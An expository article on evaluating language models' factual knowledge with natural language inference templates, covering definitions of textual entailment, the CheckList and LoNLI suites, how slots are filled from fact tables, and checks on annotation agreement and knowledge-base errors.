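# Testing what language models know with entailment templates: taxonomic, geographic and world facts

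## What textual entailment is and where facts come in

Textual entailment is the relation between two short texts when a reader of the first can conclude that the second is true. A reader of "Patrick lives in Lahore" can conclude that "Patrick lives in Pakistan" is true. The first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. Judging such pairs is called recognising textual entailment (RTE) or natural language inference (NLI). Most current datasets label each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The Lahore pair is labelled entailment. If the hypothesis were "Patrick lives in Norway", the label would be contradiction, at least for readers who assume that a person lives in one country at a time. "Patrick has a sister" would be neutral, because a reader cannot tell from the premise whether it is true.

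Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury (2021), in *Trusting RoBERTa over BERT*, used the Lahore pair to test whether language models have basic geographical knowledge. Nothing in the two sentences connects the city with the country, so a reader who had never heard of Lahore ought to answer neutral. The expected label depends on a background fact, and the test has three parts:

- P, the premise: Patrick lives in Lahore.
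- F, the background fact: Lahore is in Pakistan.
- H, the hypothesis: Patrick lives in Pakistan.

P yields H only when combined with F. Strictly speaking, the step also needs a rule that whoever lives in a city lives in the country around it, and no such rule holds for every predicate. For example, the same fact about Lahore does not lead from "Patrick is the mayor of Lahore" to "Patrick is the mayor of Pakistan". A model that has the fact may therefore still need to work out what follows from it.

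Most later work builds on a definition of entailment from a competition that the research network PASCAL held in 2005. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006) wrote in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* that a text T entails a hypothesis H when people who read T would typically conclude that H is "most likely true". Their definition assumes a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. In formal semantics, which is stricter, T entails H only if H is true in every possible circumstance where T is true. The Lahore pair fails the stricter test because borders change, and the city was part of British India until 1947. It passes the PASCAL test if the reader knows some geography.

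MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, draws the same contrast with a premise about several airlines in a poll that saw their costs grow, and the hypothesis that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. An ordinary person would accept the step, although every airline might in principle have kept quiet about its costs. (The step also needs the fact that airlines are companies, which hardly anyone would notice supplying.)

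The claim that P alone does not yield H is therefore true only in the strict sense. In the PASCAL sense, P does entail H, because the reader already knows F. A knowledge template, which is a premise and hypothesis with slots for names of this kind, is designed for entailments that hold in the PASCAL sense but not the strict one. Its writer assumes that a reader knows F and tests whether a model does too.

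F also must not entail H by itself, because then the premise is unnecessary. The US standards institute NIST put this condition into the annotation rules when it ran the competition. NIST's *Textual Entailment Search Pilot* (2009) words it as "text and knowledge entail H, but knowledge alone cannot entail H". In one of its examples, the hypothesis is that ice is melting in the Antarctic, and the text is a speaker's remark that "the problem" is man-made. The annotator has to know already that the problem is melting ice, so the text contributes nothing and the label is "no entailment".

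The Lahore pair meets this condition because "Patrick" is no one in particular, so knowing geography doesn't help a reader work out where he lives. Some pairs in the first PASCAL dataset don't meet it. In one, the text describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent state, and the hypothesis is that Yemen's national language is Arabic. The annotators marked it True, but anyone who already knows Yemen's language could do that without reading the text. The same is true of another pair, marked False, whose hypothesis is that Washington is located in Normandy.

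The first competition had only those two labels, which is awkward for testing facts. "Patrick lives in Norway" and "Patrick has a sister" would both be False, though only the first depends on knowing where Lahore is. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) describes how NIST tried a separate "unknown" answer alongside the third competition. The three-way choice later became usual.

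### How much knowledge a reader may bring

The organisers tried to clarify the vague phrase "common background knowledge" with examples. Dagan and colleagues told annotators to assume that a company has a CEO, that the CEO is an employee and that an employee is a person. They ruled out highly specific knowledge, such as the fact that Yahoo paid 1.63 billion dollars for the firm Overture. Two years later, Giampiccolo and colleagues gave further examples of permitted knowledge: a country's capital is in that country, and a prime minister is a citizen of the state.

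These are mostly general rules, but "Lahore is in Pakistan" is a particular fact, better known than the price of Overture and less certain than the link between a CEO and a company. Tarunesh and colleagues' human annotators chose entailment for the Lahore template with a confidence of 0.8, while most of the other templates printed beside it reached 1. Perhaps an annotator did not know the city, but the sample is small.

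In 2005, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch objected that the definition was too loose. They divided the inferences people draw from a text by their source: what the words themselves commit a writer to, what the writer takes for granted or merely suggests, and what the reader adds from generally available knowledge of the world. The last was the hardest to delimit. They argued that some PASCAL pairs fit none of these categories and should not have counted as inferences, because they required a great deal of world knowledge that many competent speakers lack. If a dataset mixes these sources without marking them, nobody can tell whether a wrong answer came from bad grammar handling or a missing fact.

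Manning (2006) replied in *Robust Textual Inference* that a narrower task would be less useful. He wanted systems to draw conclusions from a text as a human would, "bringing to bear any necessary common sense knowledge". He had applications in mind. Someone who searches for a link between cell phones and male fertility wants the article that says mobile phones can cut a man's sperm count, though the query and the article share only the word "phones". A program that extracts company officers from news should infer that a man who took "the helm" of Nokia became its CEO. Neither conclusion follows strictly from the words, so a system limited to strict consequences would miss both.

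The wide definition would be unworkable if people constantly disagreed about what follows from a text, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the first competition, two judges agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs, a moderate level after correcting for chance. The organisers discarded the pairs they disagreed on and some others that looked controversial, about a third of the original material in all. Three participating teams later judged all or part of the remaining pairs and matched the official labels on 91% to 96% of those they checked, but this high agreement was on pairs already selected for agreement.

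An entailment label can depend on a mistaken fact even when the annotators are in no doubt. In its guidelines, NIST accepts a text about the receding edge of Exit Glacier in Alaska as entailing that ice is melting in the Arctic, and lists among the knowledge required that Alaska is in the Arctic. Northern Alaska is in the Arctic, but Exit Glacier is near the state's southern coast, about 700 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle.

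A later philosophical analysis, *Defining Textual Entailment* by Korman, Mack and colleagues, offers a way out of the dispute that suits knowledge tests well. It rejects a series of definitions with counterexamples and keeps the PASCAL idea of a typical reader, with two changes. First, the reader need not draw the inference, as long as drawing it would be justified. Few people who read that Charles enjoyed a relaxing bath conclude that he has no morbid fear of bathing, though they would be justified in doing so. Second, the paper drops the "most likely true" standard, because under it "John entered a million-ticket raffle" would entail "John lost the raffle".

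Korman and colleagues conclude that entailment is relative to a group of readers. They discuss the pair "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" and "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand". New Zealanders know Tauranga as one of their larger cities, but most other people have never heard of it, so the pair is an entailment for New Zealanders but not for people in general.

For a template about cities and countries, the group is in effect people who know the facts on the list that supplied the names. The test is whether a model answers as a member of that group would. This keeps the valid part of the 2005 objection, because the template's author has to state which fact each label depends on. Under any definition, though, a model that answers neutral for Tauranga may not know the fact, or it may know the fact and apply a stricter standard for entailment.

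### Where a model's facts come from

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from their surroundings in a very large body of text. BERT and its successor RoBERTa, which were used in much of the early work on entailment templates, learned by predicting hidden words, while GPT-style models learn by predicting the next word. No one labels the text or enters facts, but a network will predict the end of "Lahore, the second-largest city in" better if its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, somehow tie Lahore to Pakistan. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this stored information parametric memory and describes it as robust for common patterns, fragile for rarely mentioned facts, and liable to go out of date. One would therefore expect a model to do better on facts about Paris than on facts about Tauranga,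 which is mentioned less often.

A pretrained BERT can fill gaps in text, but it cannot yet assign the three entailment labels. It learns to do so through fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training on labelled examples. The usual training set is MultiNLI (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs according to *LoNLI* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021). For each premise, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be true. During fine-tuning, the network reads premise and hypothesis as a single sequence, an added output layer turns its final activations into a probability for each label, and training adjusts the parameters to make the correct label more probable. The resulting classifiers do well on new MNLI pairs. In *LoNLI*'s tests, BERT labelled 84.5% correctly and RoBERTa 90.2%.

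Part of that success comes from crowd workers' habits. For example, they tend to put "not" into hypotheses that contradict the premise, and a classifier can exploit this without relating the two sentences at all. A classifier trained on MNLI does learn the format and the crowd's idea of what follows from what. But MNLI is not meant to teach where Lahore is, so a classifier that gets the Lahore pair right because it has the fact presumably learned that fact in pretraining.

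In 2019 Petroni and colleagues published a more direct test for such facts, a collection of fill-in-the-blank tests called LAMA. Each item starts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. A template for the relation turns these into a sentence with the object missing, "Dante was born in ___", and the model ranks the words in its vocabulary as candidates for the gap. If "Florence" ranks first, the model has recalled the fact without fine-tuning or a document to consult. Zhang and colleagues credit this work with the first systematic evidence that language models can recall facts from their parameters alone.

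LAMA tests whether a model can recite a fact when prompted for it almost directly. In the Lahore pair, the model has to recall where Lahore is without being asked, combine that with what the premise says about Patrick, and use the result to judge the hypothesis. This is closer to how people use knowledge in ordinary reading, but each answer is weaker evidence of what the model knows. A model that guesses "Florence" out of thousands of words has almost certainly learned something about Dante, whereas blind guessing among three labels is right a third of the time. A wrong answer is also harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to recall the fact, combine it with the premise, or use the labels correctly.

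### Which inferences need knowledge

Ordinary NLI data contain many kinds of inference, and an overall score does not separate them. In 2020 Joshi and colleagues classified them into three broad groups with a scheme called TaxiNLI, which crowd workers applied to about 10,000 MNLI pairs. Linguistic inferences stay within the text and depend on the meaning of a word, on syntax, or on verbs like "know" that imply the truth of what follows them. Logical inferences involve either connectives, such as negation, "and", "all" and "if", or deductions about space, time, cause or who "she" refers to. Knowledge inferences need something from outside the text, which is a hierarchy of categories for taxonomic inferences and other facts for world inferences.

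| Type | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Jim is responsible. | Jim is irresponsible. | contradiction |
| Logical | George and Michael are from Germany and Australia respectively. | George is from Germany. | entailment |
| Knowledge, taxonomic | Birds have feathers. | Robins have feathers. | entailment |
| Knowledge, world | Patrick lives in Lahore. | Patrick lives in Pakistan. | entailment |

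Tarunesh and colleagues adopted and extended this scheme for the template suite that includes the Lahore pair. Their taxonomic templates draw on the properties of common flowers, birds, fishes and mammals. Their world templates are more varied, covering cities and their countries, Nobel prize winners and their contributions, the fact that braking reduces speed, and popularity on social media.

The line between linguistic and taxonomic knowledge is not sharp. Dagan and colleagues counted "Guerrillas killed a civilian" as following from "Guerrillas killed a peasant". It is hard to say whether that inference depends on the meaning of "peasant" or on a fact about peasants, and probably no experiment would settle it. NIST's guidelines classify the definition of permafrost as language knowledge, though many readers would call it geology. World facts like the Lahore example are easier to classify,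 since no one thinks a city's location is part of what its name means.

Taxonomic items can break the rule that knowledge alone must not yield the hypothesis. In the table's example, most models will have learned that robins have feathers without inferring it from a fact about birds. "Patrick lives in Pakistan" doesn't have this problem. Taxonomic items can avoid it by using invented properties. If the premise were that birds have an enzyme called dorvase, a model could hardly have read anywhere that robins have it.

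### Testing answers and probing activations

All the tests described so far are behavioural, meaning that the experimenter supplies a text and looks only at the model's output, which is a label or a word for a gap. Other research examines the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer. For example, the experimenter runs sentences about many cities through a model, records the activations, and trains a small separate classifier to predict each city's country from them. If the classifier also works on cities left out of its training, the activations contain information about countries. Repeating this for each layer gives an idea of where that information is.

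A probing classifier may pick up a pattern that the model doesn't use in its own answers. Tarunesh and colleagues cite a warning from Ravichander and colleagues that BERT may not understand some concepts even where probing studies suggest that it does. In a behavioural test, by contrast, a correct answer on the Lahore pair shows that the model used the fact, if other explanations can be excluded, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or failed to use it.

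LAMA is a behavioural test, although researchers often call it a probe. It uses only the model's own word predictions and doesn't train a classifier.

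## How templates are built from collected facts

One pair about Lahore is weak evidence about a model, because the answer may be a lucky guess and Lahore may be easier or harder than most cities. Researchers therefore write the pair once, replace the names with slots, and use a program to fill the slots many times. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for doing this. They took the idea from software engineers, who often test a program by giving it inputs with known correct outputs, without looking at the code.

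### Slots, word lists and labels

A tester using CheckList starts with a capability, such as handling negation, and a sentence that depends on it. For a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative, the sentence might be "I didn't love the food." The tester turns it into a template, "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", and gives each slot a list: "didn't" and "can't say I" for the first, "love" and "like" for the second, "food", "flight" and "service" for the third. The tool produces every combination of one entry from each list. These lists give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, and lists of 10, 20 and 50 entries would give 10,000. The tester sets the expected label, here "negative", once for all the sentences. The score is the percentage of them the model gets wrong. Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 76.4% of the sentences in a negation test of this sort.

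The tester can write the word lists, use the ones that come with the tool (first names, cities, countries), or get suggestions from a language model. For example, RoBERTa fills the blank in "I really ___ the flight" with "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts these into positive and negative.

Entailment templates are minimum functionality tests, Ribeiro and colleagues' term for sets of simple examples with known labels. Their CheckList method also includes tests that compare a model's answers before and after a change to the input. For example, changing the city in an airline complaint should not change the sentiment. Two questions about England's population should no longer count as duplicates if Turkey replaces England in only one of them.

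Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with some experience in language processing two hours to find faults in a BERT classifier for duplicate questions, and split them into three groups of six. On average, those who worked unaided wrote 5.8 tests with about 7 cases in each, and found 2.2 notable bugs. Those given a list of capabilities to test wrote only 5 cases per test but found 5.5 bugs. Those given both the list and the template tool wrote 13.5 tests with 198 cases in each, and found 6.2 bugs. Most of the extra bugs seem to have come from knowing what to test, while the templates mainly added more test cases, though such small groups allow only a rough estimate.

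### Writing the templates

CheckList's examples covered sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. Tarunesh and colleagues extended the method to NLI. Their first suite, CheckListNLI, has 194 templates for 17 capabilities. Only 11 of the templates test knowledge (6 taxonomic and 5 about the world). They published an enlarged suite of 363 templates, LoNLI, in a journal in 2023, although its data files date from October 2021.

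They wrote the templates by hand rather than extracting them automatically from MNLI, which might have been quicker, because a single crowd-written pair often requires several kinds of inference at once.

The researchers first listed the phenomena that belong to a capability. For spatial reasoning, these were relative position, compass directions and comparisons of distance. For each phenomenon, the researchers then wrote several templates that were logical variations of one another. They changed the number or order of the people or things mentioned, rearranged the sentences of the premise, or spelled out a number.

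The variations matter because a model can answer a single template correctly for the wrong reason. One premise in the suite is that John is from India and James is from China. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, all correctly marked "James is not from China" as a contradiction and scored 100% on that template. All three scored 0% on a companion template, where the hypothesis is that one person is not from the other's country, which follows from the premise. The models tended to predict contradiction whenever the hypothesis contained "not", which the first template alone would not have revealed.

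When a phenomenon was hard to turn into a template, Tarunesh and colleagues either dropped it or used an outside resource. For synonyms, they paired the premise "{NAME} is {ADJ}" with the hypothesis "{NAME} is {Synonym(ADJ)}" and took the synonym from WordNet, a large database of English words and the relations between them. One author wrote the templates and the others checked that the examples were valid. The whole suite took them close to 40 hours, or less than seven minutes per template. Two annotators also labelled five instances of each template.

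### Filling slots from a table of facts

Most of the templates don't depend on real-world facts. One spatial instance has the premise that Manchester is 67 miles from Pittsburg and 27 miles from Kansas, and the hypothesis that Manchester is nearer to Kansas. The geography is wrong, but the label is right because the inference depends only on the premise. A program can therefore choose the cities and distances at random.

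A program can't fill every slot independently in the template that pairs "{NAME} lives in {CITY}" with "{NAME} lives in {CTRY}". With 50 cities, each in a different one of 50 countries, there are 2,500 ways to fill the two place slots, and only 50 match a city with its country. If the program filled the slots independently, 98% of the instances labelled entailment would have the wrong label. It has to take the city and country from the same row of a table of true facts, such as Lahore and Pakistan, and can choose only the person's name independently.

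Some other templates have linked slots. In one about counting, the number of children in the hypothesis depends on how many names the premise lists. A program can count the names, but someone has to collect facts such as where Lahore is. Suggestions from RoBERTa would not help much, because it would complete "Lahore is in ___" with whatever it had learned about Lahore, and a test made from such answers would leave out the facts that RoBERTa lacks.

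For the 2021 suite, Tarunesh and colleagues took properties of flowers and animals from Wikipedia, and also used a list of Nobel laureates and pairs of cities and countries. Some templates apply the Wikipedia properties of a category to its members, so if birds have a property, robins have it too. Others go from a thing's properties to its category, which is valid only if nothing outside the category shares those properties. For example, laying eggs can't be used to identify birds, because fish also lay eggs.

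Each knowledge template has only 100 instances, against 1,000 for each of the others, because these facts had to come from other sources. This gives 183 × 1,000 + 11 × 100 = 184,100 instances, consistent with the published figure of 184,000. Knowledge templates make up about 6% of the templates but only 0.6% of the instances, so raising a model's score on them from 0% to 100% would raise its average over all instances by only about 0.6 percentage points.

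The number of instances can also be much larger than the number of facts. Twenty cities and fifty first names make 1,000 instances but test only 20 facts, and a model that lacks the fact about one city will probably fail most of the fifty instances that mention it. The data files in the public release, Microsoft's *LoNLI v1.0*, have columns for the premise, hypothesis and label but none for the background fact, so scoring each city separately requires recovering the cities from the sentences.

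The LoNLI paper gives 1,000 instances for every template, including the knowledge templates, which matches its total of 363,000 instances from 363 templates. To reach 1,000 for the knowledge templates, the paper may have added facts or combined the existing ones with more first names.

Tarunesh and colleagues report the same suite-wide accuracies for LoNLI as for the earlier 194-template version: 59.4% for BERT, 54.6% for DistilBERT and 68.2% for RoBERTa. The figures for two other models also match. Adding 169 templates could hardly have left all five averages unchanged to the first decimal place, especially as the later paper describes training its own BERT and DistilBERT, while the earlier one used public versions. The figures most likely belong to the smaller suite.

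### One template from table to instances

A small version of the Lahore template is enough to show the procedure. Suppose the fact table has three rows, Lahore–Pakistan, Mombasa–Kenya and Porto–Portugal, and the list of names has Helen and Patrick. If the program draws Helen and the Mombasa row, it can make these pairs:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | How the program gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
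| Helen lives in Mombasa. | Helen lives in Kenya. | entailment | both places from one row |
| Helen lives in Mombasa. | Helen lives in Portugal. | contradiction | country from another row |
| Helen lives in Kenya. | Helen lives in Mombasa. | neutral | one row, sentences exchanged |
| Helen lives in Portugal. | Helen lives in Mombasa. | contradiction | country from another row, sentences exchanged |

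With *m* names and *n* cities, each in a different country, there are *mn* entailed pairs. Each city can be paired with *n* − 1 wrong countries, so there are *mn*(*n* − 1) contradicted pairs with the city in the premise. Three cities and two names give 6 entailed pairs and 12 contradicted ones. Fifty cities and two names give 100 entailed pairs and 4,900 contradicted ones, so a builder who wants balanced labels has to sample the contradictions.

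Swapping values reliably produces a false statement only if each subject has a single correct value. India and Pakistan each have a city called Hyderabad, so exchanging one country for the other would not produce a contradiction. More problems of this kind arise with Nobel laureates. If the program replaces Francis Crick's contribution with that of James Watson, who shared the prize, the new statement is still true.

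The builder has to remove city-states from the table before generating neutral pairs. Someone who lives in Kenya may or may not live in Mombasa, so that pair is neutral, but someone who lives in Singapore the country also lives in Singapore the city, which makes that pair an entailment.

A more serious difficulty is that a model with no information about Mombasa should answer neutral to all four pairs, which is the correct answer for the third. The third pair is therefore useful mainly in combination with the fourth. If a model answers neutral when Helen lives in Kenya and contradiction when she lives in Portugal, it has probably used the location of Mombasa.

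### Why neutral instances are scarce

Tarunesh and colleagues found neutral instances hard to create automatically, and LoNLI has fewer of them than of either entailment or contradiction. A fact table helps with those two labels because a hypothesis built from a true row is entailed, and one with a wrong value is usually contradicted. A neutral pair needs a hypothesis that readers can't settle from the premise and what they already know, and a fact table doesn't list such hypotheses. A program might pair "Helen lives in Mombasa" with "Helen speaks Swahili" because the table has no entry for Helen's languages. But many readers would think the hypothesis most likely true, which is enough for entailment under the PASCAL definition. "Helen has a sister" is safely neutral, but a model can label it correctly without knowing anything about Mombasa.

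In LoNLI, most of the examined keywords appear about equally often with entailment and contradiction, so a model gains little by associating a word with one of those labels. But LoNLI has few neutral pairs, so a model that hardly ever answered neutral would also lose little. In MNLI, the three labels are about equally common, so a classifier trained on it learns to treat neutral as far more likely than it is in LoNLI.

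Giving every filling of a template the same label also makes high scores hard to interpret. Tarunesh and colleagues took a RoBERTa model already trained on MNLI and fine-tuned it on 1% of LoNLI, about ten instances per template. It then scored 100% on the world templates. Ten sentences can't teach a model the countries of cities they don't mention. RoBERTa may have already known where the cities were and learned only that the task requires this knowledge, or it may have learned which label goes with which sentence pattern. Entailed and contradicted pairs in the same wording, as in the first two lines of the table above, would distinguish these explanations.

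### Hand-written and rule-generated sets

Templates are a compromise between writing every pair by hand and generating them all with formal rules. For *FANCY*, Rocchietti, Achena and colleagues (2022) wrote 4,000 pairs by hand, about 1,000 each on negation, category hierarchies, common-sense knowledge, and verbs such as "know". They labelled the pairs in both directions. For example, "Granada is in Spain" entails "Granada is in Europe", but the reverse is neutral.

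This gives more variety than a template does. In one pair, the premise is that Dickens is buried in Westminster Abbey and the hypothesis is that he rests in London. In another, the premise is that Caesar was assassinated in 44 BC and the hypothesis is that he died before the birth of Christ. But the set has only 60 pairs on world knowledge. RoBERTa got 26 of them wrong, and with so few pairs the margin of error on the error rate is about 12 percentage points.

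Using real people and places also brings back a problem from the first PASCAL dataset. A model that has learned that Granada is in Europe can accept the hypothesis without using the premise. In the reverse direction, the fact that Granada is in Spain can lead the model away from the expected answer, neutral. An invented resident of Granada would have avoided both problems.

Neutral is the most common label in FANCY, with 1,622 pairs, compared with 1,406 for entailment and 968 for contradiction. Many of the neutral pairs come from hierarchies, because reversing an entailment such as "all of these are birds, so all are animals" automatically gives a neutral pair. But in the common-sense part, neutral is the least common label, with 254 of 1,000 pairs. Perhaps people find neutral pairs harder to invent when the label depends on facts.

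In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2020) used rules to generate all their examples. A semantic fragment is a small part of English whose entailments can be stated exactly. They made eight, with at least 5,000 pairs for each of the six on basic logic. The other two use a hand-coded hierarchy in which a poodle is a dog, a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. If the premise is "All dogs danced", replacing "dogs" with the narrower "poodles" gives an entailed hypothesis, and replacing it with the wider "mammals" gives a neutral one. After "some", the directions are reversed, so "Some dogs danced" entails "Some mammals danced". The program creates contradictions through simple edits such as negating the verb.

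Neutral pairs are therefore easy to generate, but only because the vocabulary is so small, about 100 words. The labels are correct as long as the rules and the hierarchy are correct. Still, a simple network that saw only the hypotheses learned to label 56.7% of the hierarchy pairs correctly, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34%. Richardson and colleagues consider this a poor result for the network, but it means that a fair number of pairs can be labelled without the premise.

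| | FANCY | LoNLI | Semantic fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | authors write each pair | about 40 hours for the templates | expert work on rules, then extra pairs are almost free |
| Coverage of facts | varied, but few of each kind | a few kinds of fact | one small hierarchy |
| Control | wording and fact change together | wording stays fixed while names change | rules fix wording and label |

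The fixed wording of a template is an advantage for testing facts. If a model gets Porto right and Mombasa wrong in otherwise identical sentences, the difference must come from the names.

### Templates filled from knowledge bases

The knowledge part of CheckListNLI was limited by the need to collect facts by hand, but builders can now take facts in bulk from public knowledge bases. These store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, which are also the starting point for LAMA's fill-in-the-blank items. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) uses them to build items closer to entailment. Its program takes category facts from Open English WordNet and facts about named people and things from YAGO, and puts them into fixed sentences of the form "A … is a …". It then uses the structure of the knowledge base to combine the sentences. It pairs two facts about the same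 thing where one follows from the other, chains two steps up a hierarchy, or creates contradictions from neighbouring categories that can't both apply to one thing. A language model acts as a judge to filter the large pool of candidates.

Facts collected in bulk can contain errors. Most tests that use them draw on Wikidata, a knowledge base that volunteers edit. In preliminary experiments, *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) found notable inaccuracies in Wikidata's triples, which can make a model's correct answer count as wrong. The paper therefore uses YAGO, whose logical constraints exclude about 28% of Wikidata's triples. To guard against outdated entries, it keeps only the YAGO facts that also appear in Wikidata.

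*AutoTestForge* (2025), which presents an automated testing framework, considers it inefficient that a test case usually covers only one capability. But this limit is worth keeping for knowledge templates. If the Lahore hypothesis also contained a negation, a wrong answer might be due to either the negation or the city.

Language models can also write the templates. Tarunesh and colleagues mention TestAug, a 2022 framework in which GPT-3 helps generate test examples, and a current model could probably draft several hundred templates in minutes. This is fairly harmless if the model supplies only the sentence patterns. If it also supplies the facts, it may make the same mistake as the model under test, and the test will then score that mistake as correct.

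## How the labels and facts in templates are checked

If a template or an entry in the fact table is wrong, every instance that uses it is affected. To look for such mistakes, Tarunesh and colleagues asked two annotators to independently label five random instances of each template. This came to 970 instances for the 194 templates of 2021 and 1,815 for the 363 templates of LoNLI. They describe the LoNLI annotators as proficient in English and experienced in labelling language data. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81 both times. The match may be a coincidence, or the later paper may repeat the earlier figure, as it seems to do with the model accuracies.

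### What an agreement of 0.81 means

Cohen's kappa corrects the raw agreement between two annotators for the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of instances on which the two annotators chose the same label. The chance agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would match if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

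If both annotators answered entailment 45% of the time, contradiction 45% and neutral 10%, which is plausible for a suite with few neutral instances, then the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10² = 0.415. With a kappa of 0.81, the observed agreement is p_o = 0.415 + 0.81 × 0.585, or roughly 89%, so the annotators disagreed on about 108 of the 970 instances. If the three labels were equally common, the observed agreement would be 87%, so the assumed shares make little difference.

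Corrections for chance agreement make a large difference when one answer dominates. Two researchers sorted 101 pairs of written explanations for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026). They agreed on 89% of the pairs, but their kappa was only 0.74. *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a larger gap. Two annotators judged facts from DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia. They agreed on 97% of one set, but a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.70.

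Kappa can be undefined for a single template. If every instance is an entailment and both annotators always answer entailment, then p_o and p_e are both 1 and the formula gives 0/0. A check on the Lahore template alone therefore has to use raw counts.

### What five instances per template can show

Only 55 of the 970 instances came from the 11 knowledge templates. The annotators had about 108 disagreements in all, and kappa would have been the same whether these included all 55 instances or none of them.

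Five instances are also too few to find occasional bad fillings. If 10% of a template's instances have a wrong label, the chance that a random five contain none of them is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A checker needs 29 instances for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label. Even if 45% of the instances were bad, a random five would include none of them about one time in twenty.

A further problem is that kappa compares the annotators with each other and not with the template's label. The suite has two templates with identical wording, in which the premise is that some of the balls are purple and the hypothesis is that all of them are. One has the label neutral, because "some" logically leaves "all" open. The other has the label contradiction, because people who say "some" usually mean "not all". Two annotators who agree perfectly on this pair still contradict one of the templates. (BERT, DistilBERT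 and RoBERTa all answered contradiction, and so scored 100% on one template and 0% on the other.)

The LoNLI paper also prints an example in which Martin and Jill are each the child of Susan, and the hypothesis is that Susan has at least two children. The hypothesis follows from the premise, but the expected label is contradiction, and the annotators' confidence in that label is 1. Most likely the wrong example got into the table, since the 2021 version has a hypothesis with too few children.

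The confidence of 0.8 for the Lahore template also needs careful interpretation. If it is a share of ten judgements, from two annotators on five instances, then eight were entailment and two were not. An annotator who refused on principle to use outside knowledge would have rejected all five instances, which would give 0.5. Another template does have a confidence of 0.5. In it, toothpaste and eyeliner are on a table, Jane asks for the eyeliner, and the hypothesis is that she did not ask for the toothpaste. Half the judgements were entailment and half were neutral, as if each annotator had kept to one reading.

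For the Lahore template, then, unfamiliar cities, ambiguous names or slips seem more likely explanations than a strict idea of entailment. The single number is consistent with two possibilities. The annotators may have agreed on all five instances and both rejected the same one, perhaps because the fact table had a bad row. Or they may have disagreed on two instances, perhaps because one of them did not know the cities.

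### Errors in the facts

The facts need to be checked separately from annotation, because annotators may believe the same falsehood as the person who compiled the table and so fail to catch it. For example, NIST guidelines put Exit Glacier in the Arctic.

Even a list of cities and countries can contain ambiguous names. There is a Hyderabad in both India and Pakistan, and a Manchester in both England and New Hampshire. "Helen lives in Hyderabad" may still count as entailing "Helen lives in India", since the Indian city is much larger than the Pakistani one. Adding a province to the premise would make clear which city is meant but would also give away part of the answer, so it is simpler to drop the name from the list.

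Other facts change or are disputed. Russia has controlled Sevastopol since 2014, but most states regard it as Ukrainian, so whichever country a template names, some informed readers would dispute the label. Cities rarely change country, but prime ministers and population rankings change often, so a table of such facts needs a date. Otherwise, a model's correct answer can be marked wrong because the table is out of date.

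Some sources also record "part of" relations as "kind of" relations. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2025) report in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* that ConceptNet, a public network of everyday concepts, contains the links "Stockholm is part of Sweden" and "Sweden is a type of Europe". They combine the two to conclude, correctly, that Stockholm is part of Europe. The error does no harm in a template about where people live, but it would do a lot in a template about inherited properties. If Sweden were a kind of Europe, as a robin is a kind of bird, it would inherit false properties such as being a continent and containing dozens of countries.

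It is hard to say how common false facts are in Wikidata, because the available figures mostly count something else. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) cites an estimate by Santos and colleagues that over a million statements (0.24%) give one of several values for the same subject and relation but lack a qualifier required by Wikidata's rules. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021), which covers all 1.15 billion statements of December 2020, uses the statements that editors had removed as a sign of inaccuracy. YAGO's constraints exclude 28% of Wikidata's triples. None of these figures is a rate of false statements, because a true statement may lack a qualifier, and a false one such as "Lahore is in India" can satisfy the rule that cities must be in countries.

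*From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (2015) does estimate accuracy, but for facts that programs had extracted from web pages. The researchers could compare 650 million of these with Freebase, a large knowledge base, and about 200 million were correct, or roughly 30%. The real figure was probably higher, since Freebase lacked many true facts about obscure subjects. Accuracy also varied widely between relations. It was below 30% for 44% of them and above 70% for 13%. The average for a whole knowledge base is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of its city-country pairs, and someone who builds a template from those pairs has to check that relation separately.

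### When people disagree about the label

People can accept the same facts and still choose different labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether such differences are only noise. They took pairs from five datasets and asked 50 people to rate each on a scale from definitely false to definitely true. After filtering, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

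If the raters differed only through carelessness, the ratings of a pair should cluster around one value. For each pair, the researchers held back ten ratings, fitted a single bell curve and then a mixture of several curves to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the ten. One cluster was enough for most pairs. But 20% of pairs had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra clusters generally helped to predict the held-back ratings. Asking more people about those pairs would only have measured the split more precisely.

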